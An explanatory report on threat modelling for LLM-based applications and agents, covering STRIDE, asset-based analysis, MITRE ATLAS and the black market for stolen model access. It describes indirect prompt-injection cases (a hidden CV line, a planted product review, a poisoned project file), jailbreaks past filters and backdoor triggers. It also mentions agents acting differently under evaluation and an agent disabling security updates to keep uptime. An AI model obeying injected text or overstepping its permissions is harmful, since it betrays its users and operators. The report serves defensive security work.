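# Anticipating adversary interest in AI systems: what attackers gain from a model and the systems connected to it

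## What an AI system consists of and what threat modelling asks

Threat modelling means working out, before an attack, who might attack a system, what they would want from it, how they could get it and what to do about it. The written result is called a threat model. Software engineers have done this for more than two decades, and agencies such as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now ask AI developers to do it too.

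An adversary, or attacker, is a person, group or automated agent that tries to make a system serve purposes its owner has not permitted. An asset is anything in or behind the system that has value to its owner or to an attacker. The attack surface is all the points where an attacker can put something into the system, take something out or make the system act.

### The parts of a deployed system

Many of the AI systems that companies now deploy are built around a large language model, which is software that takes in text and produces more text, one short piece (a token) at a time. The model is only one part of the system. Following a single request through a tool that recruiters use to sort job applications shows the other parts.

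The user is the person or program that sends a request. In this example, a recruiter asks whether a candidate suits a vacancy. The request goes to the application, the ordinary software that checks who is asking and assembles the text for the model, called the prompt. The prompt begins with the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions for every request, such as to score each CV against the advertised requirements. Next come the retrieved documents, which the application fetches from files, databases or the web as the request requires. Here they are the CV and the job advertisement. The model turns the prompt into an output, a step developers call inference. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, determine that output. If the output calls for an action, the application carries it out through a tool, a function outside the model that can look something up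 or change something, for instance by booking an interview. Logs record what went in, what came out and which tools ran.

Real requests often take a less direct path, because what a tool returns usually goes back into the prompt. An agent is a model that takes actions through tools, often over many steps, and it can repeat this loop many times before the user sees anything. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six security agencies from five countries add memory and planning workflows to the list of parts, and note that some agents can create sub-agents.

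The parts also tend to belong to different companies. The international *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2023) describe the arrangement of one provider and one user as increasingly uncommon, because providers build other firms' software, data, models and remote services into their products. This makes it hard for end users to see who is responsible for security.

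Each of these parts can also be an asset. The 2023 guidelines list models, data, user feedback, prompts, software, documentation, logs and assessments of a model's unsafe capabilities. Some of these represent a large investment, and some would help an attacker. Logs are easy to overlook, but a full log holds a copy of any confidential material that has passed through the system, so it needs at least as much protection as the original.

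### The four questions

Much of modern threat modelling is based on four questions. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement by fifteen practitioners, lists them as what a team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about the problems it finds, and whether it did "a good enough job". Many people know the first as "what are we building?", and the introduction to Adam Shostack's textbook, which appears online as Packt's *How To Use This Book*, uses nearly that wording.

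Shostack, who refined the questions between 2006 and 2014, later replaced the word "building" with "working on". *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains that "building" implies a team must analyse the whole product, including parts it finished long ago and would now find very hard to change. "Working on" keeps attention on what the team can still change. The usual answer is a diagram of the parts and the data that moves between them, though Shostack accepts any drawing that helps people agree on what they are working on. A useful diagram also marks the trust boundaries, where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. In the recruiter's tool, one such boundary lies between the candidate, who wrote the CV, and the application that fetches it.

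The second question is deliberately loose. Engineers can spend an afternoon debating the definition of "threat", and executives may not follow the technical vocabulary, but anyone can say what might go wrong. More structured methods exist for teams that want them.

For the third, Shostack borrows four options from risk management. A team can mitigate a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. Elimination often means giving up a feature. Shostack's example is a company that collects pictures of identity documents at sign-up, never uses them again, and has to guard them for as long as it keeps them. The recruiter's firm might likewise decide to use the model to score candidates but not to book interviews.

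Asking whether the job was good began as a mechanical check of whether the team had drawn a diagram, found threats, filed them as tickets and fixed them. Over a longer period, a team can ask whether penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in), bug reports and incidents turn up fewer or milder problems than before. Shostack thinks the Manifesto's "good enough" suits organisations that are just starting but draws attention away from the long run, where it is hard to say what "enough" would be. The six agencies behind the Australian Signals Directorate guidance of 2026 warn that agents built on language models may change their behaviour during an evaluation. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence for these systems than for a conventional program.

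### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers usually work out what can go wrong with a system by considering three properties. Confidentiality means only people entitled to information can obtain it. Integrity means data and behaviour stay as the owner intended. Availability means the system works when its users need it.

All three apply to AI. The NCSC's *Machine learning principles* gives a confidentiality example in which a chat assistant that accepts any input may let an attacker reach its system instructions or private data. Integrity fails if someone who labels training examples deliberately mislabels some of them and the model learns to misjudge similar cases. This is a form of poisoning, which means altering training data, stored memory or reference documents to change a model's behaviour. For availability, the 2026 guidance describes sponge attacks, in which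 an attacker sends inputs that use so much computing power or memory, or trigger so many calls to other services, that the system has little capacity left for other users.

One failure can lead to another. The six agencies describe a hypothetical case in which several agents plan, retrieve and execute tasks for one another. A small coordination flaw makes them pass the same vague subtasks back and forth until resources run short. Some agents then produce false outputs, which the agents downstream accept as true. In this state, one agent selects a malicious tool, whose instructions spread to a neighbouring agent and expose sensitive documents. No single bug explains the whole sequence, which affects availability first, then integrity and finally confidentiality.

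For this reason, the NCSC asks designers to work out how each failure of the model would affect everything around it. This includes what would happen if the model's error rate suddenly rose, and how anyone would notice, since nobody can rely on the model to detect the rise itself. It also includes what would happen to the larger system if the model stopped working as intended.

### How a model differs from ordinary software

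Much of this also applies to ordinary software, such as a payroll program. The six agencies advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks, because AI systems run on ordinary hardware, software and networks and face many of the same threats as other systems. But treating the language model as just another piece of software would leave at least three things out of the threat model.

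Most consequentially, a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, illustrates this with a recruiter's tool. The tool instructs the model to score a CV and then pastes in the CV. A candidate has hidden a line in the CV that tells the system to approve the candidate for interview. The model may act on that line as though the developer had written it. This is prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. Security specialists call the CV case indirect because the candidate has no access to the tool and only wrote something that the tool later processed.

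SQL injection is an older weakness that resembles prompt injection. An attacker types part of a database command into a web form, and a careless application passes it to the database, which runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the user's text to the database separately so that the database never interprets it as a command. David C argues that language models offer no place to apply such a remedy, because they process instructions and data alike as a sequence of tokens from which they predict the next one. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training models to prioritise the system prompt, marking outside content as data, or trying to detect attacks. Filters that block known phrases help less, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

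David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that designers should regard the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a component with high privileges that a less privileged party induces to misuse them. On this view, the threat modeller should assume that injection will sometimes succeed, and that the damage could include anything an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. David C also passes on a rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, the recruiter's tool could not book interviews while reading a stranger's CV. The argument rests on how present models work and does not prove that no future design could separate the two kinds of text. Assuming that some injections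 will succeed is still a sound basis for planning, because a defence built on that assumption loses little if fewer do.

The definition of prompt injection has changed. An earlier NCSC post described it as a user creating an input that makes the model behave in an unintended way. David C places the weakness in how developers join their own instructions to untrusted content in one prompt, then treat the response as if a firm boundary separated the two. The newer wording expands the possible attackers from people who log in to anyone whose words might end up in a retrieved document.

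A model also learns its behaviour from training data, whereas a conventional program's behaviour is written in code. A reviewer who finds a fault in the application can usually identify and change the lines responsible, but the weights contain no such lines. As the NCSC points out, whoever creates, processes or labels the training data has direct influence on the model's behaviour. The attack surface therefore includes work done before the system existed. Related models can also share weaknesses, so if a company announces that it adapted a particular open model, an attacker can develop an attack on the public version and try it on the private one. The NCSC concludes that developers should weigh each disclosure rather than publish nothing, because openness also helps others defend themselves.

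Learned behaviour can go wrong with no attacker present. The six agencies give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require a restart. Analysts would miss this problem if they began a threat model with a list of enemies, but they might find it by asking "what can go wrong?"

The remaining difference is that the model's capability is itself worth stealing. The Australian Signals Directorate guidelines of 2023 distinguish two routes. An attacker can obtain the weights and run the model, or send the model many queries and reconstruct its functionality from the answers. The second route is hard to close because the service exists to answer queries. Model theft matters less to a firm that rents access to a supplier's model, since it has no weights to lose, though its prompts and its customers' data remain worth taking.

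### How official advice came to cover the whole system

The NCSC first set out its thinking in *Principles for the security of machine learning*, published in August 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. Its staff produced the principles by red teaming (playing the attacker) against a generic machine learning workflow. They arranged the advice by stages in a system's life, from the first requirements to decommissioning. The centre published a revised edition on 22 May 2024, according to DataGuidance's *UK: NCSC updates ML security principles*.

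The NCSC's 2022 text says that "An ML model is often just one of many components in a system". The 2024 revision repeats the sentence almost word for word but changes the emphasis. In 2022 the sentence appeared in a principle with the short title "Consider failure modes". By 2024 the title was "Model the threats to your system", a heading that the international guidelines had used the year before. That version told developers to draw up a high-level threat model early, refine it during development, and update it once they had studied the attacks specific to machine learning.

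The examples changed as well, and they show the shift more clearly than the titles do. To illustrate how a design team should respond to a known vulnerability, the NCSC in 2022 described a system with uncontrolled inputs, where wrong outputs would have catastrophic consequences. It suggested adversarial training, which exposes the model to hostile inputs while it learns. The 2024 edition replaces this example with a chat assistant open to prompt injection, and suggests filtering what users can enter and limiting the sensitive data the model can reach. These newer measures change the system around the model instead of trying to make the model itself more robust.

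Advice on AI agents goes further in this direction. The six agencies wrote in May 2026 that every component of an agentic system widens the attack surface. In August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions, the NCSC issued interim advice pending formal guidance. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that organisations should threat-model an agent's prompts, tools, networks and accessible services, and choose controls based on the results. They should not rely solely on safeguards built into the model, because attackers can bypass these. When assessing the damage a compromised agent could do, they should also include every credential it holds (any password, key or token that authorises it to use a service).

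Shostack warns that some practitioners widen the scope too far in this way. They worry about threats that appear only when parts combine, so they examine more and more of the system, and their own team can act on a shrinking share of what they find. Shostack recommends that each team examine the part it is working on and, ideally, compare notes with the others. That is probably the better use of time for conventional software, but prompt injection makes the approach harder to defend for systems that contain a language model. The team that accepts CVs sees a harmless document, the team that looks after the model sees a prompt in the expected format, and the team that runs the calendar sees a valid request from a trusted application. None of them could find a mistake by examining only its own part, so somebody has to follow the text all the way from the candidate to the calendar.

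## Mapping the system and listing what could be wanted from it

A team needs a map of a system to follow a piece of text all the way through it. The first steps in building a threat model are to draw this map and then to ask what an attacker could do with each thing of value on it. A small invented system can illustrate both steps.

In this invented example, an online retailer runs a support assistant built on a large language model. The model runs on a supplier's servers, and the retailer pays for each use through a secret key that identifies its account. The assistant reads customers' chat messages and the product reviews that anyone can post on the shop's public pages. Its account on the retailer's systems can read the order records of all 40,000 customers and the internal policy notes that tell staff when to grant refunds and exceptions. It answers in the chat and can refund up to $50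 without approval.

### Step one: draw the system

The map has to show components, data flows, permissions and trust boundaries. A team can build it in this order:

1. List the model and every connected component, meaning any data source, tool, account, supplier or server that exchanges data or permissions with the model.
2. Draw an arrow for each flow of data and note who can write that data. A product catalogue contains outside text if independent sellers write the descriptions.
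3. Record what each account, key and tool can do, taking this from the live settings.
4. Mark the trust boundaries.
5. Trace one ordinary request through the drawing, then trace the work around it, such as logging and staff review. Add whatever is missing.

Trust boundaries need the most thought. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI agents (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), singles out two: the point where outside content, such as a web page or an email, enters the text the model reads, and the point where the model's output becomes a command to a tool. The survey treats the model as an "untrusted code generator", so other software should check each command before running it.

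In Dehghantanha's example, a user asks a coding assistant to find a popular software project and set it up. An attacker has added an instruction to the project's description file. The assistant reads the file, treats the instruction as part of the job and runs the attacker's program. The attack crosses both boundaries, so a check at either one might stop it. The retailer's engineers could easily miss the output boundary. They may trust the model's replies because the replies come from a paid supplier, even though a stranger's review may have shaped them.

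This is the map of the retailer's assistant, with every detail invented:

| Part | Who can put something into it | What it holds or can do | Trust boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Any customer | Carries questions in and answers out | Customer to retailer |
| Product reviews | Anyone | Text the assistant reads to answer product questions | Public to retailer |
| Application | The retailer's developers | Builds each prompt; holds the paid key and the login for the assistant's account | Outside text joins the retailer's instructions here |
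| Hosted model | The application, through the prompt | Returns answers and requests to use tools | Retailer to supplier and back |
| Order records | The shop's order system | Details of 40,000 customers, all open to the assistant's account | Model to private data |
| Policy notes | Support staff | Internal rules on refunds and exceptions, all open to the assistant's account | Model to private data |
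| Refund tool | The assistant and support staff | Pays up to $50 without approval | Model to money |
| Logs | The application, automatically | Copies of chats, retrieved records and tool requests | Outside text to staff |
| Staff console | Support staff | Shows chats and logs, edits policy notes, approves refunds above $50 | Staff to records and money |

### Where maps go wrong

A common mistake is to map only the model. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes research on attacking AI as also often centred on the model or its training pipeline. For example, researchers may count a model as vulnerable if a hostile input changes its classification or if an attacker can infer something about its training data. The retailer could not learn from either test whether a product review can trigger a refund.

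*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides an agent into seven layers: the underlying model, its reasoning and planning, memory, tools, coordination with other agents, the wider ecosystem of suppliers and plug-ins, and governance. Chu objects to sorting threats only by type of attack, because threats of the same type can need defences in different places. A tiny mathematical change to an input and a false document planted in an agent's memory can both count as "adversarial inputs", but the defence against the first belongs in the model and the defence against the second in the software that manages the memory.

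The layers make a useful checklist for a draft map. The retailer would have nothing to enter under memory or coordination with other agents, but it should still write "none" beside each, so that somebody has to change the entry if a developer later lets the assistant remember past chats.

Logs and staff tools are easy to omit because they play no part in answering a customer. But an attacker who reached the retailer's logs would not need the order database. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) also counts the results of testing and monitoring as an asset, because a record of where a model fails can guide the next attack. Dehghantanha adds that an attacker might alter the logs to hide what happened.

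The staff console also matters because text written by strangers can reach it through the chats and logs, and the staff who use it can approve larger refunds than the assistant can. If the retailer later added a tool that summarised chats for staff, that tool would read any hostile text in them while serving users with more authority than customers have.

Recording intended permissions instead of actual ones is harder to spot, because the map looks complete. Suppose that, according to the design document, the assistant looks up the order of the customer it is talking to, but the account it uses can read every customer's orders. A team that copied the document's description onto the map would wrongly conclude that the assistant could reveal only that customer's order. Dehghantanha lists over-broad tokens (credentials that allow more than the job needs) as the usual precondition for attacks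 through connected services. The survey also warns that a system that retrieves documents without checking access rights may show users material they aren't allowed to see.

The surest check is to sign in with the assistant's own credentials and request an order it has no reason to read. The team should test the refund limit the same way. In this example, the payment system enforces the $50 limit. If the limit were only an instruction in the prompt, an attacker might persuade the model to ignore it and issue any refund the payment system allowed. The team should also find out whether anything limits the number of refunds, since the $50 limit applies to each refund and not to the total.

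### Step two: ask what each asset is good for

The team now asks, for each asset, what an attacker could gain by reading it, changing it, blocking it or using it as the retailer does. Someone who read the order records could sell them, or send convincing scam messages to customers waiting for parcels. Someone who read the policy notes would learn which complaints staff accept without proof, and someone who could edit the notes might change every answer that relied on them. Someone with the paid key could run the model at the retailer's expense. The chat would be useful to anyone who wanted to tell customers something false in the retailer's name.

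Some assets matter only because they lead to others. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give the example of encrypted personal data, where the encryption key is worthless on its own but a thief has to read both the key and the data. In the retailer's system, the login for the assistant's account is likewise valuable only for what it gives access to, so it belongs on the list.

The list can be in any order for now, since ranking is a separate step. It is harder to know whether the list is complete. Analysts have developed several ways to search more systematically, which differ mainly in where they start.

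### Starting from the software: STRIDE

STRIDE is a list of six kinds of threat that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg drew up at Microsoft. The team checks whether each kind could occur at each part and data flow on its map. Each threat violates a security property. *STRIDE-AI*, a 2021 paper by Mauri and Damiani, keeps the six threats and rewrites the properties for machine learning.

| Threat | A case in the retailer's assistant | Property in STRIDE-AI |
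|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: posing as someone else | A person in the chat poses as another customer | Authenticity: the model verifiably produced the output |
| Tampering: changing data | Someone rewrites a policy note | Integrity: unauthorised third parties cannot change or add to information used or produced during the model's life |
| Repudiation: removing evidence to deny an action | Someone deletes the log entry for a refund | Non-repudiation: nobody can deny that the model produced an output |
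| Information disclosure: taking sensitive information | A reply includes another customer's address | Confidentiality: using the model exposes only its input and output |
| Denial of service: exhausting resources | Someone floods the chat until other customers get no answers | Availability: the model gives useful outputs, clearly different from random noise |
| Elevation of privilege: gaining higher rights | A customer induces the assistant to use its refund rights improperly | Authorisation: only authorised parties can submit inputs and receive outputs |

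The AI version is most useful to organisations that train their own models. Mauri and Damiani describe how each kind of data can fail, then link the failures to the six threats. Labelled training data fails if someone deletes enough items, adds enough false ones or changes enough labels. Validation data, which developers use during training to judge when to stop, can be more fragile, because a single altered item may raise the measured error enough to end training too early. Mauri and Damiani applied the method to a European renewable energy company that uses machine learning to predict equipment failures.

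Their definition of confidentiality also covers what a model reveals about its training data. Suppose two models are trained on the same records, except that one record in the first model's set is replaced by a random one in the second's. If the first model is confidential, an observer can learn no more about the replaced record from watching it than from watching the second. Some methods fail this test by design, such as a nearest-neighbour classifier, which must store its training data because it labels each new item by finding the most similar training example.

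These definitions fit the retailer less well. It doesn't train a model, and its main privacy risk lies in what the application puts into the prompt. If the prompt contained another customer's order and the model repeated it, the model would have exposed only its input and output, which the STRIDE-AI definition of confidentiality allows. The original STRIDE category of information disclosure does cover this leak. By contrast, the assistant violates the AI version of authorisation from the first day, because it reads reviews from people the retailer has never authorised. Recording this violation is still useful because the team must then decide whether the assistant needs the reviews.

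STRIDE suits a team of software engineers who have a diagram and are designing or changing one part of the system. They need little knowledge of AI attacks to use it. It does not show how threats to different parts combine, or which unusual attacks a language model makes possible.

### Starting from the assets

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, who work at Intel, start from what an attacker could control. They argue that methods based on individual attacks scale badly, because defenders have to analyse the product again for each new attack and often cannot see inside the components they buy. Their method sorts the AI parts of a system into eight types of asset:

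- inputs
- outputs
- details about outputs, such as confidence scores
- datasets
- model parameters, including the weights
- the criteria for testing and monitoring
- the results of testing and monitoring
- hyperparameters, the settings that govern a model's design and training

For each asset, the team records which of nine capabilities an attacker could have. Four involve reading: seeing the whole asset, seeing part of it, inferring something about it, or observing when the system uses it. Four involve writing: changing anything in the asset, making limited changes, influencing it indirectly, or adding to it without being able to read it. The ninth is withholding the asset from its users.

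The capability to add without reading, which the paper calls "contribute", matters most for language models because prompt injection requires nothing more. A reviewer on the retailer's site controls every word of the review but cannot see the customer's question or the rest of the prompt. Because the review is part of the prompt, it can influence the output, which can include a request to use the refund tool. Someone with no access to the retailer's systems may therefore influence a payment. An engineer used to thinking in terms of read and write access might overlook this risk.

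The team then compares these capabilities with a list of known attacks, each described by the minimum capabilities it requires. In a backdoor attack, for example, an attacker plants a hidden trigger during training that later makes the model give a chosen answer. This attack requires the ability to add to the training data and to make limited changes to later inputs. An attack is in scope if, for each requirement, the team has recorded a capability at least as strong. The team can check a new attack against the same record without redoing the analysis.

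The paper examines a system called Enterprise RAG. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which the application looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. The documents in this system include a company's files, emails, chats and technical databases. One model converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a database stores the lists so the application can find passages related to a question. Users sign in and ask questions through a gateway. Filters check the text before the application builds the prompt and after the model answers.

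The analysis groups the assets into four zones. In the first three, an attacker might steal or poison the company's documents, insert false entries into the processed data, or extract the prompt from the model. In the fourth, monitoring, an attacker might alter the logs or read them for clues about the defences.

The authors then considered one attack, a jailbreak, which means getting a model to ignore its safety rules. The attacker has to write specially formed questions, get past the filters and receive the unfiltered answer. Any user can write questions and see whatever answers the filters let through, so the outcome depends on the filters. The authors judged the protections around the documents and the database to be strong, but thought that sophisticated prompts might get past the filters, so they concluded that the company should concentrate its effort on the filters.

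The case shows how the method can narrow a long list of worries to one weak point, but it is a demonstration on paper, with no reported attempt to get past the filters and no comparison with another method on the same system. It also relies mostly on reading, writing and executing instead of the nine capabilities, so it does little to show that the finer scale is worth the extra work. The method depends on a store of attacks that was still under development when the paper was written.

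Asset-centric modelling is still a good choice for a company that builds on other people's components. The retailer cannot inspect how its supplier trained the model, but it can write down what it assumes about the training and why. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues accept evidence such as the supplier's reputation, records of where a component came from, and wide use and study by others. Reputation is weak evidence on its own; the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns that pre-trained models and third-party datasets can bring an existing compromise into a system. Writing an assumption down at least lets the team revisit it when news about a supplier arrives.

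### Starting from known attacks: MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. The tactics follow the stages of an attack, from reconnaissance and gathering resources to exfiltration (getting data out) and impact. A team picks an attack, places each step on its map of the system and checks whether the system would allow it. If every step is possible, the attack belongs in the threat model.

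Suppose the retailer works through an indirect prompt injection aimed at other customers' orders. The attacker learns that the assistant reads reviews and posts one containing an instruction. When a customer asks about the product, the model follows the instruction and uses its account to retrieve somebody else's order. The attack stalls there because the answer appears in the customer's chat, which the attacker cannot see. An attacker who opened a chat as a customer would see the answer. Working through the steps shows the team where a defence already exists, perhaps by accident, and which later change would remove it. For instance, a new tool that let the assistant send emails might allow it to send the order to the attacker.

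The main weakness of this approach is that a catalogue contains only attacks that somebody has recorded. Dehghantanha matched the survey's categories to ATLAS and found techniques for most of them, including prompt injection and the poisoning of reference documents and agent memory, but found no direct equivalent for the spread of malicious messages through a network of agents. The survey also compared its categories with a list of the top ten risks for language model applications from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. The 2025 edition has no dedicated category for agent memory or for communication between agents.

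Published research has similar gaps. Chu sorted 116 papers by the layer of the agent they concerned and by how quickly the attack or problem took effect. Some papers fitted several categories, so there were 144 entries. Only nine of these, about 6%, concerned slow or hidden threats in the three highest layers: coordination between agents, the ecosystem and governance. Chu regards these threats as the most severe. They include attacks that build up over many sessions or lie dormant in a model's weights. One person did all the sorting without a second person checking it, so the exact share is uncertain. But the imbalance is large enough that a team working only from published attacks is likely to overlook slow ones.

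ATLAS is therefore better for checking a list than for creating one. It suits teams that are planning a test, deciding what to monitor, or asking whether a newly reported attack would work on their system. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues likewise recommend combining their method with catalogues of attacks. The retailer would do best to start from its assets, because it owns no model but holds a lot of customer data. It could then use STRIDE whenever it changed a part such as the refund tool, and ATLAS to look for attacks it had missed.

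### Published lists of goals and attack surfaces

A list of attacker goals offers another check. Dehghantanha's survey names seven:

- taking data
- subverting the system's behaviour or safety rules
- gaining privileges
- wasting resources or running up bills
- committing fraud
- persisting, which means keeping a lasting foothold
- compromising the supply chain

The survey separates goals that cause damage directly, such as taking data or committing fraud, from goals that mainly make further attacks possible, such as gaining privileges or persisting. Subverting behaviour can be either. A team can use this distinction to find entries in its list that stop too early. For example, "The attacker gains access to the staff console" is incomplete until the team adds what the attacker would do there.

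The survey also divides the attack surface into eight areas and links each to attackers' likely goals. The last column below applies them to the invented retailer.

| Attack surface | What the attacker usually needs | Goals the survey links to it | In the retailer's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and content | A way to send input or publish content | Take data, subvert behaviour, gain privileges | Chat messages and reviews |
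| Document indexing | The ability to change the collection | Take data, subvert behaviour, persist, compromise the supply chain | Policy notes, through a staff account |
| Document retrieval | Unvetted sources or weak access control | Take data, subvert behaviour | Order records open to one account |
| Tools | A tool with weak checks on its inputs | Subvert behaviour, gain privileges, waste resources | Refund tool |
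| Connected services | Over-broad tokens | Take data, gain privileges, waste resources, commit fraud | Paid key and the assistant's account |
| Stored memory | Memory the attacker can write to | Take data, subvert behaviour, persist | None on the map |
| Several agents | An open message channel or weak authentication | Subvert behaviour, persist | None on the map |
| Supply chain | Trust in a plug-in or other dependency | Persist, compromise the supply chain | Model supplier and software libraries |

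The retailer should not copy the links in the survey's table unchanged, because the table does not connect tools with fraud. A tool that pays refunds is an obvious target for fraud, so the retailer would have to add that link itself. The survey's written summary does make the connection, but it treats tools and connected services together.

The evidence behind the list is also uneven. Dehghantanha and Homayoun graded their sources and found that peer-reviewed work supports most of the attacks on tools and document retrieval. One study they cite, LLMSmith, found 19 flaws in 11 agent frameworks that could let an attacker run code. The evidence on defending groups of agents comes mostly from papers that have not been peer reviewed. This matters little to the retailer for now because it has only one agent.

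The NCSC has published a list from a different angle. According to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*, its paper defines seven classes of attack:

- finding out how a model is built or behaves, which the paper calls characterisation
- working back from a model to the data it learned from, known as inversion
- poisoning the training data
- corrupting the training process itself
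- manipulating what goes into the model
- tampering with the model's stored files
- attacking the hardware

A table in the paper links each class to one or more of eight possible goals. Digital Watch names seven of them: scouting the system, degrading its performance, using up its resources, planting behaviour that stays hidden, avoiding detection, extracting data, and reaching further into the surrounding system.

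The NCSC limits its framework to attacks that exploit weaknesses specific to how a machine learning model is designed, trained or operated. This makes it valuable to a company that trains models, particularly since Dehghantanha's survey has no separate area for hardware, but much of the retailer's risk would fall outside it. For example, someone could copy the paid key from a careless developer's laptop without exploiting any weakness in the model. The NCSC regards ordinary security controls as the foundation and notes that many defences specific to machine learning are still immature.

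Teams that need shared terms for these goals can use the taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The 2025 edition classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge (NIST, 2025). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft successor released on 9 November 2026, keeps this arrangement and adds a separate index of attacks on agentic systems, which NIST (2026) describes as the draft's focus. The draft uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the previous edition used "AI", so a search for the older term may miss relevant passages. Public comments close on 18 December 2026, and some definitions may change after that.

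## Gains from running the model on someone else's account

The paid key in the retailer's application is valuable even to a thief with no interest in the shop or its customers, because the thief can use it to run the supplier's model at the retailer's expense. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, which means using or reselling access to a language model without permission while someone else pays for it. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026) dates the practice to May 2024 and compares it with cryptojacking, in which intruders mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers.

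THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) lists service charges, exhausted quotas and disrupted operations as possible results even when the intruder takes no company data. A threat model that counts only stolen data would leave these out.

### Why inference is worth stealing

Stolen access to a model is easy to sell because a working AI key is useful to anyone who wants to use a model, and the buyer can test it with a single question. A thief selling stolen customer records has to find a buyer who knows how to exploit them. In *Inside the underground market for AI access*, Kirk (2026) found sellers advertising stolen session tokens, the pieces of data that keep a user logged in, along with programs that check whether the tokens still work. Some sellers charge 70% to 90% less than the official price. Kirk works for Okta, which sells login and identity software.

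Stolen access also hides the attacker's identity. If a criminal uses the retailer's key to draft scam messages, the supplier's records show the retailer as the user. Kirk warns that stolen AI accounts make it much harder for investigators to trace malicious activity to its source. Resellers can also use a reverse proxy, a server that collects customers' requests and passes them on through many stolen accounts. Morin notes that this conceals the stolen credentials, so a buyer may never learn whose account is being billed. The supplier could also suspend the retailer's account because of the criminal's activity.

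Some buyers want a service that isn't available to them where they live. Users in China, for example, cannot directly reach the leading American models, because China blocks them or the providers do not offer them there. Kirk thinks it highly probable that people in China are getting around these restrictions. The evidence is indirect and concerns fake accounts more than stolen ones. In one month, Okta logged over 105,000 sign-up attempts at an AI video company from 251 IP addresses. Many used throwaway email addresses or popular Chinese email services, but the connections came largely from networks in Lebanon, Indonesia and Thailand.

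A stolen key also gets the thief past the provider's checks on the customer, such as location, identity, payment and any earlier ban. An established account may have passed checks that a new customer would fail. The model will still refuse whatever it was trained to refuse.

Finally, an attacker can use the access only to hurt the victim. A competitor or an angry former employee could send meaningless requests until the retailer's budget ran out. The attacker would earn nothing, but the retailer would pay as much as if the attacker had sold every request.

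### How thieves find, test and sell access

*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) gives the best description of the whole trade. Cohen and Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, ran honeypots, decoy services that record what attackers do to them. Between December 2025 and January 2026, these recorded about 35,000 attack sessions against what looked like exposed AI systems, an average of 972 a day.

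The attackers began by searching the internet for model servers that accepted requests without a password. Companies that run models on their own machines sometimes leave a server open by accident, often on a system meant only for testing. The attackers scanned with bots and used Shodan and Censys, search engines for internet-connected devices. They began trying to exploit a server within hours of its appearance in the results. Their targets included customer-support chatbots with no login and no limit on use.

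An open server is worth little to a thief who doesn't know what it can run. Computers linked to a site named silver.inc tested servers an average of two to eight hours after a scan found them. They tried placeholder keys (dummy values that developers use while building software), listed the available models and assessed the quality of the answers.

The site then sold access to more than 30 model providers at a 40% to 60% discount. It advertised on the chat services Discord and Telegram and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency. Morin points out that a market like this lets people with no technical skill buy access to a compromised AI system.

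Cohen and Fogel present the scanner, the tester and the shop as one supply chain. Their evidence is stronger for the link between the tester and the shop, which shared infrastructure, than for the link to the scanner, which rests on timing. They accept that silver.inc may have just watched public scan results. The 35,000 sessions are attempts on decoys, so they show how often attackers tried but give little indication of how many companies lost money. The total probably includes other people's activity. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from what Pillar considers a separate group, which was looking for servers that connect models to files, databases and other tools.

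A thief who wants access to a paid service can steal a credential instead of scanning. Infostealers, malicious programs that copy secrets from infected computers, collect credentials in bulk. Kirk examined files from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries, posted on Telegram in August 2026. They contained thousands of valid session tokens for technology and AI companies, and dozens of valid keys in plain text. A stolen session token lets the thief skip the password and any second login check. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in*, a technical account of the same files, explains that sellers give some data away to attract subscribers. Many people may therefore get the same stolen key.

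Some cheap access involves no stolen key. A service called Poison Claude collected the $100 credits that Amazon's cloud business gives to new accounts and used them to pass customers' requests to Anthropic's Claude models. Its operators misconfigured the service and accidentally revealed that it had nearly 900 active users. This is useful evidence of demand, but here Amazon bears the cost. Free credits also make the advertised discounts hard to interpret. Kirk's range of 70% to 90% is steeper than silver.inc's, but the two describe different sellers, and free credits may account for some of the gap. The difference does not show that the price of stolen access fell during 2026.

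### React2Keys: stealing keys by the thousand

In November 2026 one attacker automated the search for keys on a much larger scale. CloudSEK's *React2Keys* disclosed the campaign on 30 November. The attacker exploited React2Shell, a flaw in a popular set of tools for building websites. The flaw lets an outsider run code on a server without logging in. A fix had been available for almost a year, but many servers remained unpatched.

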